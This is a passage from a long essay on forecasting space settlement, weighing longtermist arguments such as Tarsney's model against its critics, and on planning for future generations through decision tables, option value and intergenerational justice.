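Forecasts of dates also need wider ranges. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside those ranges more than 25% of the time. Telling people to widen their ranges helped little, because they didn't know how much to widen them. A better method is to start with the range for the reference class and multiply its width by √(1 − ρ²). With our enthusiast's ρ of 0.2, the range keeps 98% of its width, so her knowledge of rockets and life support should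 hardly narrow it.

The wider range should include earlier dates as well as later ones. Robots that could build and repair a whole industry would make settlement possible sooner than past projects suggest. Because of that possibility, the probability of a settlement by 2076 should be above zero, though it doesn't justify expecting one.

### Choosing a number

Averaging all the answers would give too much weight to the high ones, and the methods aren't independent, because they use many of the same failures. It makes more sense to use the inputs that best suit a settlement that can survive without Earth. The closest reference class for self-sufficiency starts at about 4%. A first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 gives 4.5%, and assumptions that fail as quickly as they did in the 1960s and 1970s give about 4%. This agreement isn't strong confirmation, because the inputs were chosen partly by judgment.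 A central estimate of 5% seems reasonable, with a defensible range of 1% to 15%. The figure should be higher for a settlement that still relied on supplies from Earth, and much higher for a staffed base.

A forecaster could use the following procedure for another claim or date:

1. Write down exactly what must exist and by when, including whether it can depend on supplies from Earth.
2. Record an intuitive probability before looking at any base rates, so that it's clear later how much the evidence changed it.
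3. Try at least three reference classes. Include abandoned projects, and explain which class is closest to the hardest part of the claim.
4. Compare the time left with past slippage, then calculate the chance from the years without success. Use several starting dates and first-year chances, and reject any that would have given absurd forecasts in the past.
5. List the assumptions that have to last, give a range of hazard rates, and average the survival chances, not the rates.
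6. Ask what the probability would be if the main argument were wrong, and combine the two answers.
7. Publish one probability and a range, along with the evidence that would change them. Ten more years without a settlement would lower the 24% estimate only to 19%, mostly because less time would be left. Healthy animals born and raised over several generations in Martian gravity, or a base that made most of its own spare parts, would be reasons for a much larger change.

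## Does unpredictability cancel the value at stake in settling space?

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. Its supporters point out that the future could contain far more people than the present, especially if people settle other stars. If they are right, even a small chance of settlement could matter enormously. The obvious objection is that nobody can predict what effects our actions will have thousands of years from now, so we should judge them mainly by their nearer effects.

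Unpredictability greatly reduces the value at stake but doesn't necessarily cancel it. The answer depends less on how likely people are to settle space than on how long the effects of today's actions last. It may also depend on whether it is reasonable to act on tiny probabilities of vast benefits.

### Two ways to spend a million dollars

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tests the objection by comparing two ways for a charity to spend $1 million. It could fund health aid in poor countries, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, at about $3,000 per life saved and 30 healthy years per person. Or it could fund research on preventing pandemics, to reduce the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years.

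To estimate what the research would achieve, Tarsney supposes that everyone on Earth works on nothing but survival for a thousand years, and that this raises the chance of surviving by one percentage point. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10¹⁶ hours. A million dollars hires ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, so its share of the improvement is

0.01 × 20,000 ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴,

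or 2 in 100 trillion. He thinks the true figure is probably much higher, because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the last. But he chose pessimistic numbers on purpose, to see whether longtermism could survive them.

The research keeps its value only while it makes a difference. Tarsney calls anything that ends the difference an exogenous nullifying event. If humanity survives because of the research but a war wipes everyone out in the year 5000, the research stops mattering then. It would also stop mattering at the point when, had humanity died out without it, another intelligent species would have evolved to take our place. Unpredictability affects the calculation through the rate of these events, because people who can't tell which effects will last should expect theirs to fade sooner.

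### Settlement as a growing sphere

In Tarsney's cubic growth model, people start to settle other stars in the year 3022 and spread in every direction at a constant speed. The settled region is a sphere, so it has eight times the volume whenever its radius doubles. In slightly simplified notation, the expected value of the research is

p × ∫₀ᵀ [E + V × n(s(t − d))] × exp(−rt) dt.

The integral adds up the value of every year from 3022 until year T. One unit of value is the 10,000 years of healthy life that the health aid buys, so the research is worth more than the aid if its expected value is above 1.

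| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in 3022 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| t | Years since 3022 | |
| T | Years until the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ |
| E | Value of civilisation on Earth, per year | 600,000 units |
| V | Value of civilisation around each settled star, per year | 30,000 units |
| d | Delay after 3022 before settlement of the stars begins | 0 years |
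| s | Speed at which settlement spreads | 0.1 light years per year |
| n(x) | Number of stars within x light years of Earth | See below |
| r | Nullifying events per year | Unknown |

The figure for E is roughly the value of human life on Earth today. For V, Tarsney assumes that an average star supports 300 million people whose lives are about as good as happy lives now, and he admits that the 300 million is rather arbitrary.

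He assumes 0.000022 stars per cubic light year within 130,000 light years of Earth, a region that includes the Milky Way, so n(x) = (4/3)πx³ × 0.000022. Farther out, n(x) is the Milky Way's 200 billion stars plus 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each additional cubic light year. The last part of the integral, exp(−rt), is the chance that nothing has nullified the research by time t, given a constant hazard rate r.

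We can find the break-even rate by hand, because the value on Earth and the stars outside the Milky Way hardly affect it. After t years, settlers have reached about 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ × t³ stars, worth about 0.00276 × t³ units a year. Adding up t³ × exp(−rt) over all future years gives 6 ÷ r⁴, so the research is worth about

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 0.00276 × 6 ÷ r⁴ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ ÷ r⁴.

This equals 1 when r is about 0.000135. The research therefore beats health aid if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years on average, a risk of about 1.3% per century.

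At exactly that rate, the research contributes most about 22,000 years after 3022. By then it has only a 5% chance of still making a difference, but settlers would have reached about a million stars. Even if r were only 1 in 100,000, nearly all of the value would come within one or two million years, so the payoff doesn't depend on the universe's last trillion years.

### If nobody leaves

Tarsney's other model, the steady state model, leaves out the stars. Humanity stays on Earth, either because travel between stars is impossible or because nobody wants to go, and each year is worth as much as the last. The expected value is then

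p × E × ∫₀ᵀ exp(−rt) dt,

where T is now 500 million years, about the earliest that the brightening Sun might make Earth uninhabitable. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1 ÷ r, so the research is worth about

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000 ÷ r = 0.000000012 ÷ r.

The break-even rate is therefore about 0.000000012 per year, or one nullifying event every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth could exceed that rate by itself.

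The thresholds are so far apart because one formula contains 1 ÷ r and the other contains 6 ÷ r⁴. Dividing r by ten makes the research ten times as valuable on an Earth where nothing grows, but 10,000 times as valuable in an expanding civilisation. The table gives the research's value as a multiple of the value of health aid.

| Nullifying events per year | With settlement | Without settlement |
|---|---|---|
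| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 449 billion | 1.2 |

The low threshold without settlement also depends on Tarsney's pessimistic inputs. In *Summary*, Thornley gives a less pessimistic version in which $1 million reduces the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion and Earth eventually supports a hundred times as much value as today. The threshold then rises to 0.006, so the longtermist argument doesn't strictly require space settlement.

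Applying an ordinary forecast discount changes the break-even rate with settlement surprisingly little. If people have only a 5% chance of ever spreading between the stars, the research keeps 5% of its value, but because of the fourth power, the break-even rate falls only from 0.000135 to about 0.000064. At a 0.1% chance, it is still about 0.000024. A delay has even less effect. If settlement happens 500 years later than forecast, the rate falls only to 0.000133. Discounting a settlement forecast as heavily as the evidence suggests is therefore not enough to show that the forecast is unimportant.

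### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Nobody knows the value of r, and the average over its possible values can look very different from the result for the likeliest one. Suppose r is probably 1 in 1,000, a rate at which the research is nearly worthless compared with health aid. But suppose we also give a 1 in 1,000 chance to expansion between the stars and, if that happens, a 1 in 1,000 chance to an r of 1 in a million. Both are true with a probability of one in a million, and the research is then worth about 47.4 million units. That possibility alone contributes

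0.000001 × 47,400,000 ≈ 47 units,

so the research beats health aid by 47 to 1, even though it probably does almost nothing.

Tarsney also considers a future in which people build Dyson spheres, structures that surround stars and capture nearly all their energy, and use that energy to run simulated minds. Each star might then support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives. Thornley reports that including a one in a million chance of this future makes the research over a hundred billion times as valuable as the aid.

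These results depend on very small probabilities. In the 47 to 1 case, the chance that the charity's money makes the difference and that both optimistic assumptions hold is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶, or 2 × 10⁻²⁰. A fair coin is about as likely to land heads 65 times in a row. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer such a small chance to a certain, modest benefit whenever the possible benefit is large enough.

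The usual example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to have supernatural powers and promises an unimaginable number of happy lives in return for your wallet. You can't be completely certain that he is lying, and he can always promise more, so someone who simply maximises expected value has to hand it over. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry argue in their critique of Tarsney's paper that such a person shouldn't be thinking about stars at all, because offers like the mugger's would dominate every calculation. Longtermists who rely on the 47 to 1 result need a principle that lets them act on a chance of 10⁻²⁰ but still refuse the mugger.

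In the notes to the published version, Tarsney mentions his own rule for when we may ignore small probabilities, which depends on how unsure we already are about the amount of value elsewhere in the world. He thinks this rule probably requires us to choose the research, but he calls such cases borderline and accepts that other reasonable estimates could reverse the answer.

He also points out that not everyone has to rely on such tiny probabilities. Someone who thinks $1 million reduces the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, and that each optimistic assumption is more likely true than not, might have to ignore a chance of 1 in 100 million or more before health aid looked better. That chance is still small, but no worse than the odds on many lottery tickets.

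People can disagree widely about the inputs. One reviewer of the paper suggested that the chance of Dyson spheres, or of settlement spreading at 80% of the speed of light, might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers this overconfident, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify such a number. Accepting it wouldn't change the 47 to 1 result, which doesn't depend on either possibility. But nobody can check whether a forecaster is calibrated even at one in a million, because that would take millions of forecasts.

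### The first thousand years

Friedman and colleagues also object that Tarsney applies r only from 3022 onwards. A sceptic who doubts that we can predict the effects of our actions even ten years ahead won't grant that those effects last a thousand years before the calculation begins. They add that the rate at which events reset the world isn't the same as our ability to know what our actions will do.

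Tarsney's model can account for part of this objection through p, the change in the chance that a civilisation exists in 3022. Any effect that fades before then should lower p, but Tarsney's p is already tiny. He cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or 1 in 10 million for each $1 million. Even if 99.9% of that effect faded before 3022, the rest would be 5,000 times Tarsney's p. Preventing extinction also requires less foresight than most long-range projects, since humanity can't exist in 3022 unless it survives the next decade.

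The harder problem is that the money might do harm. For example, a laboratory funded to study dangerous viruses could release one by accident. If a grant had a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction and an almost equal chance of causing it, p would be the small difference between those two numbers, and it could be negative. Tarsney assumes that the charity can tell whether its money will raise or lower the risk of extinction. Experience may not help much, because if humanity survives, nobody will know what would have happened without the grant.

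The critics also point out that extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, which makes settlement less important to the comparison. They count 7 billion people with about 40 years left each, or 280 billion years of healthy life (their own figure is 28 billion, apparently a slip). Even without counting future generations, the research would beat health aid if $1 million cut the near-term risk of extinction by more than 1 in 28 million. Todd's estimate is above that threshold, while Tarsney's is below it by a factor of nearly two million. So the forecast of settlement matters for this choice only if reducing the risk is much harder than Todd believes.

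### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different difficulty in his 2022 paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, which Tarsney cites. Many longtermists believe the risk of extinction is high and treat this as a reason to work on reducing it. Thorstad argues that if the risk stays high, reducing it now achieves much less than they think, because something else will probably destroy civilisation soon afterwards.

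A simple case shows why. Suppose every century of civilisation has the same value and carries a 20% risk of extinction. We can then expect

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

more centuries' worth of value. If we removed all of this century's risk, we could expect five, a gain of one century. If the risk were 1% per century instead, removing this century's share would raise the total from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one. The gain becomes very large only if the present is unusually dangerous. With a 20% risk this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's risk would raise the total from 800 centuries to 1,000.

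Growth makes later centuries worth more, but the longtermist argument Tarsney examines still depends on the danger passing. A 20% risk per century is about 0.0022 a year. At that rate, the research is worth about a fifty-thousandth as much as health aid, even with settlement. The estimates of today's risk that Tarsney collects are mostly between 0.0001 and 0.007 a year, and nearly all of that range is above his threshold for favoring the research.

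Settlement might make people safer, because those on other planets would survive a disaster on one. Tarsney accepts this for asteroids and supervolcanoes. He is less hopeful about engineered pathogens, nuclear war and artificial superintelligence. He thinks these risks matter more, and distance may offer little protection against them. People could hardly have imagined most of them a hundred years ago, so new risks may appear as old ones recede.

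A longtermist can favor the research without being confident that the risk will fall, though. If there is a 10% chance that people expand and that r falls to 1 in 100,000, that possibility alone makes the research worth about 3,300 times as much as the aid. Thorstad's argument is persuasive if the risk is expected to stay high, but for someone who is unsure, it lowers the value of the research and still leaves it worth more than the aid.

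### Would a settled future be a good one?

More people living around more stars is an improvement only if their lives are good. Friedman and colleagues argue that Tarsney's treatment of uncertainty is biased upward. He sets a minimum probability for the wonderful Dyson-sphere future and assumes that all other settlement scenarios have an average value of zero or more. But settlers might take factory farming to every planet, or create simulated minds that suffer. One star full of suffering minds could cancel the value of about 3 million billion ordinary settled stars, so even a very small chance of that future could make the average negative.

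The critics think the best futures may well outweigh the worst, and they don't believe the bias reverses Tarsney's conclusion. But the bias could still change what longtermists should work on. If the average settled future is bad, helping humanity survive and spread does harm, and improving what people would do in space matters more.

Tarsney himself raises a milder version of this worry. Settled civilisations might drift between good and bad governments or moral norms, so that the good and the bad nearly cancel over millions of years. He doubts this, because exact cancellation would be an improbable coincidence. But cancellation needn't be a coincidence if the probabilities describe our ignorance, since someone with no idea whether a civilisation in the year 50,000 will be good or bad would give each an equal chance.

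Even slight evidence in favour of good futures would restore much of the argument. Suppose good and bad futures are equally extreme, with chances of 50.1% and 49.9%. Only 0.2% of the value is left after they cancel, but the threshold varies with the fourth root of that value, so it falls only from 0.000135 to about 0.000029.

### A guess about what they will want

The value that Tarsney assigns to each settled star also depends on a forecast of what people will want. He assumes that settlers will have enough children to fill their planets with 300 million people per star, that those people will enjoy life about as much as happy people do today, and that they will keep moving outwards. When O'Neill guessed what colonists would enjoy, he had a particular design and letters from volunteers to guide him. Nobody has anything comparable for people who will be born 20,000 years from now.

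Some mistakes about what future people will want would matter much less than others. If they prefer small families or settle only a few of the stars they could reach, the estimated value per star might be 10,000 times too high. The break-even rate would then fall by a factor of ten, to 0.0000135, a stricter test that could still be met.

Being wrong about whether settlers want to keep expanding would matter much more. If they stopped after reaching 1,000 stars, the value each year would level off, and the break-even rate would fall to about 0.0000006, or one nullifying event every 1.6 million years. Tarsney thinks they may well keep going, because resources are useful for almost any goal. But that doesn't show whether anyone would spend a star's energy on happy minds, since its owners could prefer to build monuments or weapons.

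The best reply is that we can expect future people's lives to go well without knowing what they will want. Rich and free people usually arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, whatever their tastes, so their lives will probably be good by their own standards. This reply is partly convincing, but it assumes that settlers are free to choose. Children born in a sealed habitat might not be, and Hanson's race would favour the fastest settlers, whether or not they were happy.

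Tarsney compares health aid with preventing extinction, and in his calculation settlement only makes survival more valuable. The calculation therefore does not support founding a settlement soon, even if a settled future would be good. Unless an early settlement served as a refuge or changed what later settlers did, its effect would last only until somebody else would have founded one anyway. If that would have happened within two hundred years, the effect would end long before 3022.

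## How should we plan for people whose wants we do not know?

Planners can often choose well for later people without knowing what they will want. They can list a few things people might want, work out how well each plan would serve each of those wants, and favour plans that leave people able to choose. For space settlement, this usually means paying for research and reversible steps before founding anything permanent. Settlement also raises a moral problem, because children born there might not be able to leave.

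### Plans against possible futures

Iklé, the RAND researcher who wrote about changing values, argued that a forecast helps planners only if it bears on a choice. In *Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?* (1967), he wrote that a useful forecast for 2000 should compare the results of different actions and leave out any that would be the same whatever we do. A forecast of a warmer climate can be useful even if nobody can stop the warming, because people can still choose how to prepare. Many descriptions of life in 2000 had no connection to any choice, and he classed them as entertainment or spiritual edification.

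Iklé connected forecasts with choices by using a table with a row for each plan and a column for each possible future. In his housing example, the rows are three building programmes, the columns are a low and a high future population, and each cell shows how overcrowded or empty the homes would be. If a government were choosing a population policy instead, the rows would be its policies and the columns would be forecasts of the housing supply.

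Here is a similar table for a space programme, with invented payoffs.

| Plan | Few people want to live in space | Many people want to live in space |
|---|---|---|
| Found a settlement now | −60 | 100 |
| Research the obstacles and run a small base | −5 | 70 |
| Stop sending people | 0 | 0 |

Suppose there is an 80% chance that few people will want to go. The expected values are

settlement now: 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × 100 = −28,

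research and a base: 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 70 = 10,

stopping: 0.

A planner who prepares only for the most likely future will stop the programme. But research has the highest expected value, even though it isn't the best plan in either column, and that holds as long as the chance of high demand is between about 7% and 65%. The chance of high demand differs from the chance of a settlement, since many people might want to go and be unable to.

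A planner who can't put any probability on demand could compare regrets instead. A plan's regret is how far its payoff falls short of the best plan's payoff in the future that arrives. The largest possible regret is 60 for founding a settlement now, 100 for stopping and 30 for research. Research is again the best choice because its largest regret is the smallest, though it might not be with other payoffs.

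Iklé acknowledged that the table doesn't show whether the planner has thought of the right futures. Danzig (2011), in *Driving in the Dark*, a paper on national security, also recommends planning for a range of scenarios but warns that this has limits. In 1945 the Civil Aeronautics Administration could have included columns for high and low incomes and still left out the actual future, in which people were rich and flew on airlines.

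Filling in the cells is also hard because it requires forecasting both what will happen and how people will feel about it. Iklé gave the example of a chemist inventing a perfume, who can predict a new compound's boiling point but has almost no idea how it will smell. Engineers designing a Mars habitat face much the same problem. Two years before the first Moon landing, Iklé wondered whether people in 2000 would care about a new NASA exploit any more than Americans in the 1960s cared about another dam in Oklahoma.

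### The value of a larger set of options

Economists have a precise way to describe the benefit of leaving a choice open. Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, considered decisions in which someone picks a set of options now and one option from that set later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out what it means to choose sensibly between such sets.

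On the usual view, a set of options is worth only as much as the best option in it, as judged today. Kreps allowed two options together to be worth more than either alone. He assumed that people can rank all the sets consistently and that a larger set is never worse than a smaller one inside it. He also assumed that if an option adds nothing to a set, it adds nothing to that set after other options have joined it. He proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they had a list of tastes they might have later, and valued each set by the best choice they could make under each taste. With probabilities written separately, the value of a set A is

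V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s),

where p(s) is the chance of having taste s, and max u(x, s) is the enjoyment from the best option x in the set for someone with that taste.

Suppose a man is planning a gift for his newborn granddaughter's eighteenth birthday. He could buy a piano now, buy a boat now, or save money that will pay for either. She is equally likely to grow up loving music or sailing. The gift that suits her will be worth 10 to her, and the other will be worth 2. A piano or a boat bought now has an expected value of

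0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6,

but the money is worth 10, because she will choose correctly in either case. Kreps was describing people who are unsure of their own future tastes, but the calculation is the same when somebody else will choose and the planner wants that person to be happy.

A larger set of options isn't always better. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. Someone on a diet might choose a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert. Similarly, the founders of a Mars settlement might give up their return tickets so that nobody goes home during a difficult second year. This could be reasonable for the founders, but it would also bind their children, who made no such decision.

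### When waiting is worth it

Iklé suggested calculating how much to pay for the chance to decide later. One of his examples was renting furniture when you expect your taste to change. Another was wilderness. Even if most people today would rather develop a wild area, they may change their minds, and it is much easier to turn wilderness into a mine than to undo the change.

The value of waiting can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose a government can build a settlement for 100 units. It will be worth 300 if enough people want to live there, which has a 40% chance, and nothing otherwise. Building it now has an expected value of

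0.4 × 300 − 100 = 20.

If the government waits 25 years and demand is clear by then, it will build only if people want to go:

0.4 × (300 − 100) = 80.

Building now already looked worthwhile, but waiting adds 60, which is its option value. This calculation leaves out time discounting, which would reduce the benefit of waiting.

The option is worth less if the evidence is unreliable. Suppose that after 25 years the government has a test of demand that is right 80% of the time, whichever the answer. It will build in 32% of cases where people want to go and in another 12% where they don't, so waiting is worth

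0.32 × 300 − 0.44 × 100 = 52.

The option value is now 32. If the government learns nothing by waiting, the option value is zero, or negative if the delay costs anything.

Waiting is also worse than building now if the opportunity is likely to disappear, as Musk fears. Suppose research and a small base cost 20 over the 25 years, and demand will be clear at the end. Waiting is then better only if the government has more than a 50% chance of still being able to build, which corresponds to a hazard rate below about 2.8% a year. The assumptions behind the space plans of the 1960s and 1970s failed at a rate of roughly 7% a year. At that rate, the opportunity would have only a 17% chance of lasting the 25 years, and building now would look better.

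But a settlement built now would face much the same risk. It would need funding for decades, and if its supporters lost interest, it would probably never be worth 300. Fear that the window will close is a good reason to hurry only if the settlement could survive afterward.

Years of waiting may not reveal much about demand if nobody has a chance to go. A staffed base could provide better evidence, because its managers could let workers stay on after a posting, always keep a free seat home available, and count how many stay for a second or third term. Iklé noted that research funders often back several competing methods until they know more about what they will need. A space programme could do the same with lunar, Martian and orbital habitats.

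### Do we owe them anything?

Keeping options open costs money, and today's taxpayers might ask why they should spend it on strangers with unknown tastes. The philosopher Martin Golding gave them some support in a 1972 essay, arguing that we have obligations to future people only if they belong to our moral community, which requires us to know what to want for them. We know roughly what would be good for our grandchildren, but the further ahead we look, the less we know about how people will live or what they will count as a good life. Golding therefore doubted that we owe remote generations much, and even suggested that our obligation to them might be not to plan for them.

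We have plenty of evidence that we don't know what future people will want. Partridge, in *Environmental Ethics*, mentions how much the imagined 25th century changed in the 25 years between two *Star Trek* series. But he calls using such ignorance to justify indifference the "ignorance excuse". Hubin, in *Justice and Future Generations*, objects that Golding's view leads to an odd kind of relativism. It could imply, for example, that poisoning our descendants' water is wrong only if they share our ideals.

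The political philosopher Brian Barry answered the argument from ignorance in 1977. He agreed that we don't know the exact tastes of our remote descendants, but thought they were unlikely to want skin cancer or eroded soil. *Basic Needs and Sufficiency* develops a similar view into a theory of justice, under which we ought to enable future people to meet basic needs such as drinkable water, food and health care. This view is persuasive about basic needs, since people with very different ideals still need water, but it gives little guidance on anything else.

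In a 1991 lecture, the economist Robert Solow proposed a broader duty to leave later people the capacity to be as well off as we are. He thought we do not owe them any particular fish, forest or mineral. If we use up a resource, we should leave something of equal value, such as machines or knowledge. He made an exception for a few irreplaceable places, such as Yosemite.

Beckerman (1994) objects in *'Sustainable Development'* that a rule requiring compensation for used resources adds nothing to the ordinary economic goal of maximising welfare. A planner can accept that and still find Solow's rule useful as a reminder. A harder problem is that deciding what has equal value requires some idea of future tastes. For example, a new factory may not compensate future people for a lost forest if they love forests.

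Solow's proposal still suits a planner who knows little about later tastes, because knowledge and wealth, like the grandfather's money, can be used for many purposes. People in 2100 could use better medicine, cheap energy and reliable robots to settle Mars or to live more comfortably on Earth. A habitat on Mars would be useful to them only if somebody wanted to live there. The duty to meet basic needs doesn't require a settlement unless it would serve as a refuge from a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone. Extinction would end every option, so the research in Tarsney's comparison helps keep choices open even if nobody leaves Earth.

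### Keeping settlement possible without forcing it

We can make settlement easier for later people without committing anyone to moving. Today's engineers can keep rockets flying, publish what they learn about life support, and avoid filling low orbits with debris. Biologists can find out whether mammals can reproduce in low gravity.

Other actions are hard to undo. If microbes from Earth spread on Mars, later scientists might never be able to remove them or tell which organisms were native. Only a few places near the Moon's poles have both long hours of sunlight and ice nearby, so permanent ownership of these places would shut out later arrivals. A thirty-year lease would let a company use the ice while leaving the next generation free to change the rules.

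Founding a settlement would also commit people on Earth. If Turyshev's 1,000-person Mars settlement imported all its equipment, freight would cost about $250 million a year at the price Musk hopes for. At the Falcon 9 price, just lifting the equipment into low Earth orbit would cost about $7 billion a year. Taxpayers who had never wanted a settlement would have to keep paying, bring everyone home or let them die. A government can close a research base much more easily, because the people there already expect to leave.

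If nobody settles Mars this century, people in 2150 who want to live there can still start then, provided they have the technology. They will have lost time, and some people who wanted to go will have died without the chance. These losses matter, but they are usually less permanent than the effects of settling too early.

### Could the children leave?

Unlike the first settlers, their children could not consent to the risks. Parents on Earth also move to remote or dangerous places, but most of their children can move away when they grow up. A young adult on Mars would have to wait for a ship, which can make an efficient trip only about every 26 months, and somebody would have to pay for the seat.

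Her body might be a bigger obstacle. She would weigh 2.6 times as much on Earth as on Mars, and nobody knows whether bones and a heart that had developed in Martian gravity could cope. A free return ticket would be little use if she couldn't stand up on Earth. Children who grew up in normal gravity in one of Globus's rotating habitats would have a much better chance of moving to Earth.

The other settlers might also need her to stay. In a settlement of 110 people, Salotti's minimum, a single departure would leave too few to do the work. A founder might promise that every child could leave at eighteen, but the settlement could keep that promise only if it had a ship and many more people than it needed.

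Some philosophers would question whether the children had any complaint. If the parents had stayed on Earth, they would have had other children or none, so a child born on Mars couldn't say that she would otherwise have had a better life. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. The needs-based view avoids the problem by asking whether she has enough to live a decent life, without comparing her life with another she could have had. On this view, if her parents had good reason to expect crippling bone disease, they did wrong by having her there, even if she is glad to be alive.

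The children might well grow up happy, just as dialysis patients turned out happier than outsiders expected. But Barry (1997), in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, warns against judging what we leave to later people by whether they are satisfied, because people adapt to what they have. He imagines people who have learned to enjoy artificial grass, plastic trees and electronic birdsong, and thinks that something terrible would still have happened. He would instead preserve the conditions that make life worth living, including a fair range of opportunities. A park on Mars would be much like his example, but a child who had never seen a forest might reasonably resent being told that her home was terrible.

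A descendant's approval would be weak evidence that the founders had acted fairly, because the founders would have shaped her tastes. Meyer (2008), in *Intergenerational Justice*, points out that present people can influence the desires and circumstances of remote future people, who have no such power over them. Settlers' children could argue with the founders in person, but the founders would already have chosen the children's school, neighbours and air.

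Founders could reduce the problem by waiting to have children until animal studies had shown that those children could probably live on Earth. Until then, the settlement would be a base or an adults-only colony, and some of the adults who had moved there to start a family might want to go home. Before each birth, the founders could also set aside the money for the child's trip to Earth, in a fund that the settlement couldn't spend on repairs.
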